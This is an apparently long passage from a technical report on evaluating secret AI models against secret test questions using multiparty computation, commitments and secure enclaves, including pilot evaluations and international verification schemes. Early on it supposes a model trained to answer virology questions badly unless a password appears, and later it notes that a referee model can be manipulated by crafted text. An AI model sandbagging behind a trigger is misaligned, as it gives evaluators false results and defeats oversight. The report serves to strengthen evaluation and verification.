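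Even if the weights match perfectly, the public service may add hidden instructions, filters or web search, all of which change what customers can get out of it. The developer could also train the model to answer virology questions badly unless the prompt contains a password, so the institute would get a misleading score even though it tested the real weights. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate is evidence about one specific property, not a broader guarantee of safety.

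### Checking a test that nobody may read

The developer and the public need some reason to believe that the secret test is any good. Rajore and colleagues propose that an independent auditor read a random sample of the questions. If at most 95% of the questions are good, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones are all good is at most

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006.

A test that passes is very likely to contain at least 95% good questions, provided the auditor can judge each question on its own.

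This method would expose almost a third of a 322-question test to the auditor. A smaller sample gives a weaker guarantee. If a tenth of the test is bad, an auditor who samples 29 questions has a 95% chance of noticing. For a test on dangerous biology, the auditor would also need the expertise to judge the questions and permission to read them.

A dishonest institute could write good questions after hearing which ones the auditor wants to see. Rajore and colleagues prevent this by having the institute commit to every question and answer separately before the auditor chooses. The institute could still show the auditor a good test and run a poor one, so it must also prove in zero knowledge that it used the committed questions in the evaluation. Arc's polynomial check could also establish this.

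### What if someone cheats during the computation?

Commitments fix the inputs, but a party can still deviate from the protocol later. Suppose the developer holds the share 200 and the institute holds the share 63, which add up to 7 modulo 256. If the institute replaces its 63 with 73, the computation continues with 17, and the developer cannot notice. *SIMC* (2022) cites earlier research showing that a malicious client can use such deviations to extract a company's entire model from protocols that assume semi-honest behaviour. In an evaluation, the institute is the client, so developers have at least as much reason as institutes to insist on a stronger protocol.

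A common defence attaches a check value to every shared number. The parties hold shares of a secret key, say 30, that neither of them knows. The check value for 7 is 30 × 7 = 210, which is 8 modulo 101. If a cheater changes the 7 to 17, the check value should change to 5, but the cheater doesn't know the key and can only guess. With realistic key sizes, a guess almost never succeeds. The parties have to carry the check values through the whole computation, which makes it slower.

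Most protocols of this type stop when they detect cheating. A developer that expects a bad score could therefore stop the evaluation by causing an error, then blame the network. With two parties, the institute at least knows that the fault wasn't its own. With three or more servers, the parties need "identifiable abort", which reveals who cheated but takes more work. Arc first runs a faster protocol and switches to one with identifiable abort only if the first run fails. The commitments prevent anyone from changing their inputs between the two runs.

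Few systems offer any of this. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 assume semi-honest parties, 4 defend against malicious ones, and 3 are unclear on this point. Forty-nine of the 62 hide both the input and the model. The other 13 are unsuitable for a secret test of a proprietary model. A system run with public weights, as Ma and colleagues' is by default, is unsuitable too.

Stronger security slows the computation by widely varying amounts. In the PrivFair audits, it made the three-server version about seven times slower. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Privformer, an earlier system for transformers with malicious security, is about five times slower than a comparable semi-honest one. Mosformer is 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast as Privformer and another earlier system, and it can run BERT and GPT-2 without retraining them. It uses three servers, one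 of which may be malicious. The servers make their function secret sharing (FSS) keys in a form that lets them detect bad ones, and parts of the computation are repeated on different servers to catch errors.

Cheng and colleagues also found Mosformer 1.2 to 9 times as fast as several semi-honest systems, including PUMA and BumbleBee. But the comparison covers only the online phase and excludes Mosformer's resource-intensive key generation, which happens beforehand, so it doesn't show that malicious security adds no overhead.

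For an evaluation with only the developer and the institute, the closest match is SHARK (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025), a two-party system built on FSS. Larger models remain a problem. *SMASH*, which presents another system with malicious security, reports that earlier ones suffer a "performance collapse" on large language models, mainly because of the traffic needed to compute functions such as softmax and to convert shares.

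### What the score itself reveals

No protocol can protect information that the agreed result contains. If the institute sees the exact output of a layer that computes 3a + 5b, it can enter (1, 0) and (0, 1) and read off both weights. The nonlinear steps in a real model make this harder.

The number of possible results limits how much information about the model can leak. A score on 322 questions has 323 possible values, so it reveals at most 8.3 bits. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each contain 112 billion bits, so even thousands of scores would reveal almost nothing about them. If the institute instead saw the model's probabilities for all 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary, at 16 bits each, one forward pass could reveal up to 512,000 bits. About 220,000 passes could, in principle, reveal every weight. The institute could probably imitate the model with far fewer passes by training another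 model on its answers.

A score can still reveal more than the developer intended. The institute could enter one question once, a second twice and a third four times. A score of 5 out of 7 would then mean that the model got the first and third questions right and the second wrong. The institute could also run two tests that differ in one question and compare the scores.

The parties can agree on limits beforehand, such as one score per run, a maximum number of runs and a minimum number of different questions. Rajore and colleagues note that the output can be limited to whether the model passed. Lycklama and colleagues restrict audits to an agreed list of functions and recommend choosing these carefully. If the developer also learns the score, the limits have to stop it from submitting slightly different models until one passes. Buchsbaum and colleagues addressed this problem by adding noise.

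### Testing without seeing the answers

An evaluator who receives only a score can't tell what produced it. Suppose the model scores 24% on a multiple-choice virology test with four options per question, about what it would get by guessing. The model may know nothing about virology. But it may also have refused to answer, or written "The answer is C" where the marking function expected "C". Or a number may have overflowed during the computation and turned every answer into nonsense. Normally, an evaluator could find out which of these happened within minutes by reading a few transcripts.

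The evaluator also can't adapt its prompts during a run. In an ordinary evaluation, people try different instructions, give the model worked examples or let it reason for longer, because the first attempt often underestimates what a model can do. Under MPC, each attempt is a new run and needs a new set of keys. The projections above suggest that a run would take about ten hours for a 70-billion-parameter model and 322 questions.

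It helps if the institute first tries out its marking function on open models, and if both sides rehearse with a public model and harmless questions, so that they can inspect every intermediate value. In the real test, the protocol could also count refusals and answers in the wrong format, or give a separate score for each topic. Each extra count or score reveals only a few more bits about the model.

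If this isn't enough, the protocol can show the full answers to the institute alone, and the developer would still not see the questions. However, the developer would reveal more about its model and couldn't check whether the institute marked the answers fairly. The two sides could agree that the institute will open its commitments to a few questions in front of an arbitrator if there is a dispute.

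### Which mathematics has to hold?

All these guarantees also depend on cryptographic assumptions, which differ between the methods:

| Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Secret shares with a dealer or three servers | No collusion; in practice also a cipher such as AES to generate random numbers |
| FSS | No collusion with the dealer, and a cipher such as AES |
| Garbled circuits and oblivious transfer | A cipher or hash function, and public-key cryptography, often with elliptic curves |
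| Homomorphic encryption (HE) | The difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |
| Hash commitments | A hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output |
| The commitments and proofs in Arc and zkLLMPoT | The difficulty of certain problems about elliptic curves |

Secret sharing doesn't rely on unproven mathematical assumptions, but the parties must also encrypt the connections between their machines, normally with public-key cryptography, which does. ZKAudit can use a type of commitment that requires a one-time setup. More than 75 participants have contributed to the existing setup, which is secure if at least one of them was honest.

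Some of these assumptions may be weaker than cryptographers believed. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

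According to the statement, the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. The companies recommend switching to these standards sooner. This suggests the problem lies in older public-key methods, possibly including elliptic curves, but outsiders can't tell. The main post-quantum standards rely on lattice problems related to those behind HE, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't prove any particular HE scheme is safe.

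If someone broke zkLLMPoT's commitments, developers could swap their weights without detection from then on, but evaluations that had already finished would still be valid. Secrecy, by contrast, has to last as long as the weights or the questions are sensitive. Anyone who records an evaluation's encrypted traffic today could decrypt it once the encryption fails, and might then recover the weights and the questions.

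The parties can already use post-quantum encryption for their connections. Replacing the elliptic curves in a check like Arc's would be harder, because the hash-based alternative that Lycklama and colleagues tested is far slower.

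## Why do current pilots use secure hardware instead?

An enclave can run a large model at close to normal speed, even for the long written answers that are so slow under MPC. AI developers and government institutes have tried mutually secret evaluation in two pilots, and both used enclaves.

*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the second pilot, does not explain why the team chose an enclave over cryptographic MPC, but the test suggests a reason. The evaluators wanted to read the model's responses to prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. At the optimistic rates estimated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, a single 500-token response under MPC would use about 5.5 TB of keys. Google's engineers would also have had to rebuild their software around an MPC protocol, and they decided that even running the model with only open-source components would take too much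 work for this project.

### How an enclave evaluation works

Current server enclaves, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software on a physical server. Each time the enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key to encrypt everything it writes to memory. Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs have a matching mode, in which the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

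Both sides also need to know which software is running inside. Each chip holds a secret signing key, and its maker publishes a certificate for that key. To check an enclave, a party sends it a fresh random number *r* and receives the attestation

Sign(H(software), r),

where H is a hash. The party checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects. The random number shows that the enclave didn't simply resend an old report. In the Gemini pilot's design, the report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, so that each party can encrypt its secrets for this enclave and no other machine.

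A hash shows only that the enclave runs some fixed program. To learn which one, the parties need the source code and a build process that always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare the hashes.

With PySyft, OpenMined's software for such projects, an evaluation goes roughly as follows.

1. The developer and the institute agree to work together. Each can give the other a mock version of its model or test, with the right format but invented contents, to write code against.
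2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud server. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both check the attestation.
4. Each side uploads its code, and the other side reviews and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
5. The weights and the questions travel to the enclave over encrypted connections.
6. The enclave runs the evaluation, sends the agreed output to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

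The fourth step is awkward if the code contains trade secrets, such as the model's architecture. PySyft therefore lets a party hide parts of its code. A companion tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, which might include adding two matrices but not opening a network connection. The institute then knows what kinds of operations the hidden code performs, but not how the developer combines them.

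### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran the first trial, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Neither side risked real secrets, because Anthropic supplied the small public model GPT-2 and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

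Proposing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went to moving the files, running the model and returning the results. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Some of them wanted a simple sign that the enclave was secure, like the padlock in a web browser, because they faced so much technical detail.

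The researcher who proposed the evaluation could see the model's full architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would matter for a commercial model. Trask and colleagues also warned that larger evaluations would need clusters of GPUs, and that the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model.

### The Gemini pilot

Isaac and colleagues announced the second pilot on 27 August 2026. This time both sides had secrets to protect. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model with secret weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own secret prompts, which tried to elicit content that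 would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

The enclave ran on Google's cloud, using an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. A model that fits on one H100 is probably much smaller than the leading models, and the team wants to move to GPU clusters. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses themselves. According to OpenMined, Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

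*Double Blind Evals* reports no scores and no measured running time. Like the 2024 trial, it names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing power. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about the model, but it is good evidence that a large company and an outside evaluator can agree to work this way.

It also fell short of the design in ways that the team acknowledges:

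- AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary and used functions outside the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because Google's private signing keys go into each build.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The design assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer being tested. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than it would have had to trust an independent cloud provider, but less than if it had sent its prompts through the ordinary API.

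### How much does an enclave slow the model down?

Both pilot reports cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown. Independent measurements vary, depending mostly on how often data passes between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU computes at nearly full speed, but the machine has to encrypt and copy everything sent between the two chips.

Large models with long inputs do a lot of computing for each crossing. In Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), the enclave added just under 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The overhead for Llama2-7B in the TRUCE tests was also about 1%.

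*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher overhead for an eight-billion-parameter model on an H200. With inputs and outputs of 128 tokens, the enclave increased the time between tokens by 35 to 74%. The overhead shrank as batches grew from 1 to 64 requests, so an institute that runs its questions in large batches should see less overhead. Checking the attestation took a little over a second.

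Even 74% is trivial compared with the slowdowns of several hundred times that MPC caused in TRUCE.

### Looking inside a model

Some evaluators want to see a model's internal values as well as its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need this access to find hidden risks. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell works, has since tested interpretability tools inside enclaves.

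McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in the outcome. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute that copies the model's internal values as each layer runs. The paper reports that the enclave added 33 to 38% overhead.

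Most of this overhead comes from how vllm-lens runs the model. Normally, the software makes one recording of the hundreds of GPU operations needed for a token, then replays it with a single instruction. A replay would skip the tool's code, so vllm-lens turns recording off. The processor then has to send every operation separately, and in an enclave each message adds extra overhead. The breakdown below appears to come from a second model.

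| How the model ran | Without enclave | With enclave | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| With vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

For GLM-5.1, the enclave's overhead was 6.7% in normal use and 33.4% with vllm-lens. These percentages exclude the larger slowdown caused by vllm-lens itself. In the table, the tool makes the model about 3.5 times slower even on an ordinary machine, and nearly five times slower with the enclave included. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the recording off only for the layers that the evaluator wants to inspect.

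This model has more than 50 times as many parameters as the largest model anyone has fully run under MPC. As with probes under MPC, the developer still has to limit which internal values the evaluator receives. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators analytical signals but no raw weights, followed by an export stage that limits how much they could extract.

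### An auditor in a box

An enclave can also hold a second model that acts as a referee, an arrangement known as an "auditor in a box". This is useful for judgements that ordinary code can't make, such as whether a written answer would really help someone grow a dangerous virus. The developer and the institute agree on an open model, its instructions and its permitted outputs. The model then processes material from both sides inside the enclave, and only its verdict comes out.

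Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores personal data safely. A model reads the company's code and database and can answer only YES or NO. The model must not keep any information between uses, and both sides must be able to check which model, instructions and limits are being used.

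Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a weaker guarantee than cryptography, because the answer is only as good as the model. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a colouring puzzle on a thousand small networks, it was right only 35% of the time. Current models are far more capable, but a dishonest party could still try to manipulate the model. If the model is open, that party can test texts on its own copy until it finds one that produces the verdict it wants.

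The referee could also leak what it reads if it can answer freely. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) trained a model not to repeat sensitive details and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that still reveals them. The model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. An evaluation that needs only a score or a YES could avoid most of the risk of a leak by allowing no other output.

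A referee might also help with the code that AVERI couldn't inspect. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could read the private parts of a program during attestation and report whether they break an agreed rule. They call this a "soft guarantee" because the model could miss something.

### The case against enclaves

Everyone who uses an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. If its signing keys leaked, whoever had them could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. Outsiders also can't rebuild the chip's lowest layer of software, because the source code is secret. *Double Blind Evals* notes, as partial reassurance, that this layer is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't use it to target one evaluation.

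GPUs add a further weakness. Shumailov and colleagues write that the H100 and H200 lack the protection for data in memory that CPUs have. These GPUs also have no built-in way to guarantee that no data remains after a job, so operators have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again.

#### Side channels

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but a server's operator may still be able to see which parts of memory a program uses and when. Such indirect traces are called side channels. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) point out that Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude important kinds of side channel from the attacks they promise their enclaves will prevent, so whoever writes the software has to deal with them.

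A program inside the enclave can also deliberately leak data through a side channel. Zhang and colleagues showed that code supplied by one party could send data to a colluding operator at 497 kilobits per second. At that rate, 322 questions of 500 characters each would leak in about three seconds, and the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model in under three days.

The measurement used a small program on an AMD processor, and nobody seems to have shown the same for a language model on a GPU. But the result makes uninspected code harder to accept. A rule against opening network connections doesn't necessarily stop a program from signalling in this way, and the risk is greatest if the party that wrote the hidden code also runs the server.

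In its *SNPeek* notice, AMD describes the techniques as already known and outside what it promises for its enclaves, and points to protective features in newer processors. Its *TDXRay* notice describes a similar tool that traces memory use in Intel's enclaves.

#### Physical attacks

In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeat enclaves on servers the attacker can physically reach. An earlier study had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack cost about $170,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), WireTap needs about $1,000 of equipment and Battering RAM less than $50. These two attacks work only on servers with an older type of memory.

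The TEE.fail attack (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) also works on newer servers. It requires physical access, control of the server's operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel attestation keys from a fully updated machine and could then sign false reports. They also ran unprotected AI software that passed Nvidia's checks. The Gemini pilot relied on the same Intel and Nvidia technologies.

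The chip makers don't regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is what enclaves are supposed to protect against. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update.

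A locked and guarded data centre keeps most attackers out. Some services now also check that an enclave is in a known cloud facility, or accept only particular chips. These measures work against outsiders but not against the owner of the data centre. Chuang and colleagues conclude that enclave users must make sure they trust their cloud provider.

Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's enclaves that lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations. The attacker has to control the server's start-up software, as cloud providers normally do.

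How much this matters depends on what the evaluator fears. The Gemini pilot was meant to keep prompts from accidentally ending up in training data, and an enclave is very good at preventing this. It protects much less against a developer that is determined to read the questions and owns the building it runs in. If the questions are dangerous or the result could block a valuable product, the institute should insist on a host that doesn't belong to the developer. The developer will probably object to the institute's own building for the same reason, so they may need a neutral data centre where both can post observers.

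### Comparing the trust assumptions

| | Enclave | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Whom both sides must trust | The chip maker and whoever has physical access to the server | Nobody else if only the two sides take part; otherwise a dealer or third server that doesn't collude |
| Where the secrets are readable | With their owners, and inside the enclave during the run | Only with their owners |
| How one side could cheat alone | Attack the server, if it hosts it | Deviate from the protocol, unless the protocol detects this |
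| Evidence that the right program ran | A signature from the chip | Checks in the protocol, if it has malicious security |
| Can the developer hide the architecture? | Yes, with redacted code | Usually not |
| A large model run this way | GLM-5.1 (about 744 billion parameters) | Llama2-13B |

With two-party MPC, a developer that takes its own server apart finds only its own weights and random-looking shares. An enclave holds the weights and the questions in the same machine, so one successful attack can expose both.

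MPC's advantage is smaller in practice, because the fastest systems need a dealer and assume that both sides follow the protocol. An institute using one would have to trust the dealer and the developer's good behaviour, while an enclave would require it to trust Intel and a data centre. It might reasonably prefer the enclave. Both approaches also depend on public-key cryptography, which enclaves use for attestation signatures and MPC uses for the connections between servers.

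### Combining the two

The parties could run MPC between two servers and put each server in an enclave from a different chip maker. An attacker who broke into one enclave would find only secret shares. Nobody appears to have published an AI evaluation that works this way, but the main strengths and weaknesses of this design are fairly predictable.

Using different chip makers would protect the secrets if one company's keys leaked. It would help less against physical attacks, because TEE.fail works on both Intel and AMD processors. Keeping the servers in separate buildings with separate owners matters more against those attacks. Attestation would also show that each server runs the agreed protocol, so using a faster semi-honest protocol would be more reasonable. The evaluation would still take at least as long as with ordinary MPC, so this combination suits short tests of small models with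 very sensitive contents.

An enclave could also serve as the dealer. It would hold only random material, not the weights or the questions, and attestation would show that it generates the keys correctly and then deletes them. Neither the developer nor the institute should host it, because a party that broke into it could unmask the other's input. Using an enclave would not change the size of the keys.

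Combining a commitment with an enclave takes less computation than combining one with MPC. Attestation identifies the software but not the weights, so the developer would publish a hash of its weights beforehand, and the enclave would hash the uploaded weights and compare the two. Hashing is very slow under MPC, but in an enclave it should take about a minute for seven billion weights.

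## Could rival companies or states use it to check each other?

Every enclave depends on a chip maker that both sides trust. Rival companies can usually find one, because many already run their models on Nvidia's chips. Rival states may not be able to. A Chinese institute would hesitate to send secret questions to an American chip, as would an American developer to send its weights to a Huawei one. Two-party MPC avoids this problem because each side can use its own machine, with chips it has chosen.

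Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers enclaves probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because their makers didn't design them to withstand attacks by the United States or China. MPC should therefore appeal most to states, but the main proposals for checking compliance with international AI agreements mostly rely on other methods.

### What do the proposals rely on?

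Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other is keeping to an agreement. For evaluations, they rely mainly on enclaves. They consider this method nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Their alternatives include a data centre that both sides trust, inspectors who watch the developer run the test, and stealing the model and testing it at home. Their chapter on evaluations doesn't mention MPC.

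*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. To keep models and tests secret, it suggests enclaves or computer clusters whose security both sides can confirm.

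They do use the phrase "multi-party computation", but they apply it to enclaves, where several parties send encrypted data to a program they have all approved. *Double Blind Evals* uses the term in the same way. Its example is Yao's two millionaires, who send their bank balances to an enclave that announces who is richer and then deletes everything. In both cases, secrecy depends on the chip rather than on secret shares.

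*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the trusted third party into the hardware. The device, called a FlexHEG, would enclose an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys. It could run an institute's test on a developer's model and release only the result. It could also sign "receipts" for the chip's work, which other devices would add up to show that a training run stayed below an agreed limit.

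Early FlexHEGs might have to compromise on security. All the states involved would also have to trust the design and supply chain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses the non-technical conditions for such trust.

Tlaie and Farrell discuss MPC itself in only one paragraph. They suggest that several companies could use it to check their combined training data for bias or safety problems without showing each other the data. They don't estimate the resources this would take. They also write that MPC reduces the risk of collusion, although the fastest protocols are secure only if nobody colludes. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but think this is unrealistic without a global authority. They consider enclaves the most promising technical substitute.

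### Checking without a jointly trusted chip

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't depend on finding a chip both sides could trust. It cites a survey that found no single technique good enough to rule out tampering during a chip's design or manufacture. Under the proposal, taps on every cable leaving a data centre would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the other state, which could later pick some of them and demand a check of the underlying data.

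The monitored state needs to know that the taps send nothing else. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as glass fibres fused together, would give that state a copy of everything the taps send. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how the later check could work. Three small clusters would stand in a sealed, guarded environment inside the monitored data centre. The monitored state, the other state and a third party would each trust a different cluster. All three clusters would receive the same data, redo the computation and compare results, and nothing would leave the environment unless the results matched. Cankaya would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical enough, but doesn't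 consider MPC.

A weakness of this design, which MPC avoids, is that the other state's cluster would handle the secret weights in readable form. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter, so this environment would need much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also proposes using commitments, but doing the checking in a neutral data centre that both states oversee.

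Engineers are already building parts of these systems. Amodo, which has a commercial interest in this approach, describes two examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Its own pilot uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and a government-funded team tries to break a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing. Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

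### A US and a Chinese institute test each other's models

Suppose a US institute wants to know whether a Chinese model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a Chinese institute wants to know the same about an American model. Each institute has 322 secret multiple-choice questions, and each model has 70 billion parameters. The two countries agree to run both tests under MPC and to share both scores.

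#### Who runs the servers?

Each country would run one server on its own territory. The American server would enter the American weights and the US institute's questions, and the Chinese server would enter the rest. This would protect each country's secrets even if the other country's government and companies worked together, as Cankaya assumes they might.

The servers could use different chips, because MPC does its arithmetic on whole numbers and all correctly working chips get the same result. Cankaya's clusters, by contrast, have to reproduce the exact order of floating-point operations to get matching results. Each country could also write its own software for the agreed protocol, so neither would have to run the other's code. But each would normally have to reveal its model's architecture to the other.

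#### Who could serve as the dealer?

The fastest protocols need a dealer or a third server, and there is no obvious candidate to run either. Neither side would accept a company from the other's country. A neutral country such as Switzerland might be politically acceptable, but it would have to keep out both sides' intelligence services. If either side's hackers copied the dealer's random masks, the effect would be the same as if the dealer had colluded with that side. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find any organisation that all major powers would trust with inspections, and finding a trusted dealer would pose the same problem.

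The two states would therefore probably use a system that doesn't need a dealer, such as the two-party system BumbleBee. At its projected speed, the 644 questions would take one pair of servers about two months, or 60 pairs about a day, with roughly 12 TB of traffic. Long questions would take more time and traffic. BumbleBee also assumes semi-honest parties, which is a poor assumption for rival states. Nobody appears to have run a model of this size with malicious security.

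#### What link joins them?

Washington and Beijing are about 11,100 kilometres apart, so a message and its reply take at least 111 milliseconds in optical fibre. If a forward pass took 3,000 round trips, as estimated earlier for Sigma at this size, the servers would wait at least five and a half minutes per batch. That delay is acceptable if each batch contains many questions. Sending 12 TB would take about 27 hours at 1 gigabit per second.

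#### Who checks the machines?

With malicious security, each side can protect its own secrets and know that the protocol ran correctly without inspecting the other's server. But to rule out a weakened model, the US institute would need a commitment to the weights and evidence that Chinese data centres use those weights, such as hashes from network taps. The two states would therefore still need monitoring equipment and inspectors.

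Baker and colleagues point out that a state will break the rules wherever it is least likely to get caught, so a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part. In their scheme, states have to test whether declared models and data follow the rules, and check that the declarations are accurate, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no secret data centres exist. MPC evaluations would strengthen only the first of these four parts.

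#### What if one side stops early?

At the end of the computation, each server holds one share of each score. If the Chinese server sends its shares first, the American server can read both scores and stop without sending anything back. Two-party protocols can't generally prevent this, because one side has to send the last message.

The two sides could limit the damage by revealing each score one binary digit at a time, starting with the most significant. A score between 0 and 322 has nine binary digits. If one side stopped after receiving the fifth digit, it would have narrowed the score to 16 values, while the other side, with only four digits, would still have 32.

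Alternatively, each side could encrypt its shares so that only the other side could read them, then send them to a neutral country, which would forward both sets once both had arrived. The neutral country would never see the weights, questions or scores, so the two sides would need to trust it much less than they would a dealer. A side could send worthless shares, but check values on the shares would reveal this.

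The agreement could also penalize a side for stopping a run. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. But machines and cables fail by accident, and Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if states treated every fault as cheating. A deliberate fault can also leak a bit of information, so the two sides should agree beforehand how many failed runs will trigger an investigation.

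Cankaya expects states to cheat only if they think they can do so unnoticed. In a model by Aumann and Lindell, cheating doesn't pay if

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

If a protocol catches half of all attempts to cheat, the penalty for getting caught must be more than twice the gain from cheating to deter it. Such a protocol can use fewer checks than one that has to catch almost every attempt. This may be enough to protect an evaluation score, but it is riskier for model weights, because a state can't take back a stolen copy.

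### Checks that need little computation

Some checks, such as comparing how much computation two countries have used for training, need so little computation that MPC would be fast enough even though it is slow. MPC is useful when the answer depends on secrets from both sides. If the countries only need to show that their totals are below a public limit, each can prove this separately without MPC.

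Suppose the two countries agree that neither total may exceed the other by more than 20%. If the totals are A and B, the protocol has to check that

5A ≤ 6B and 5B ≤ 6A.

Each country can multiply its total by 5 and by 6 before the protocol starts, so only two comparisons remain. Even after this multiplication, a total of 10²⁷ operations fits into 96 bits. A garbled circuit needs about one AND gate per bit to compare two numbers, so the two comparisons need about 200 gates, or 6 KB of encrypted tables. Even a hundred copies of the circuit, to guard against cheating, would take up less than a megabyte. The exchange could finish within a few seconds.

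The fairness calculation in PrivFair's strictest audit took about four minutes. It included many multiplications and several divisions, so a simple comparison should be much faster.

The countries would have to limit how often they repeat the comparison. If one could change its own number each time, it could halve the possible range of the other's total with each attempt, narrowing it by a factor of about a million in twenty attempts. Both should therefore commit to their totals beforehand. MPC can't show that the totals are true, so they would need to come from a source that both sides trust, such as FlexHEG receipts.

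Checking whether two states hold the same model or dataset is even simpler. They can compare hashes openly, because the hash of a large secret file reveals nothing useful about its contents. The comparison only detects exact copies, since changing a single weight changes the hash.

Hashes don't protect data that the other side can guess. Suppose the United States has a list of a million AI chips that it believes smugglers have diverted, and China has a list of a million chips in its declared data centres. They want to know how many chips are on both lists. If they exchanged hashed serial numbers, each could hash every possible serial number and decode the other's list.

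The double encryption that LinkedIn uses solves this problem, because producing a matching code requires both sides' keys. Each country would encrypt both lists, a total of two million items. At 50 microseconds per item, this would take 100 seconds on one processor core, and each country would send about 64 MB. If they shuffled the lists before returning them, they would learn only the number of matches. Both should commit to lists of a fixed size, so that neither can add millions of guesses. This method usually relies on elliptic curves, so it is a poor choice for lists that must stay secret for decades.

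The next table compares these checks with larger ones. The times for the chip lists are for one processor core per country, and the time for the test is for one pair of servers.

| Check | Approximate time under MPC |
|---|---|
| Compare two computing totals | Seconds |
| Count matches between two lists of a million chips | Two minutes |
| Recompute the hash of a secret model with 3.9 million parameters | More than 30 hours |
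| Ask a 70-billion-parameter model 322 questions | A month |
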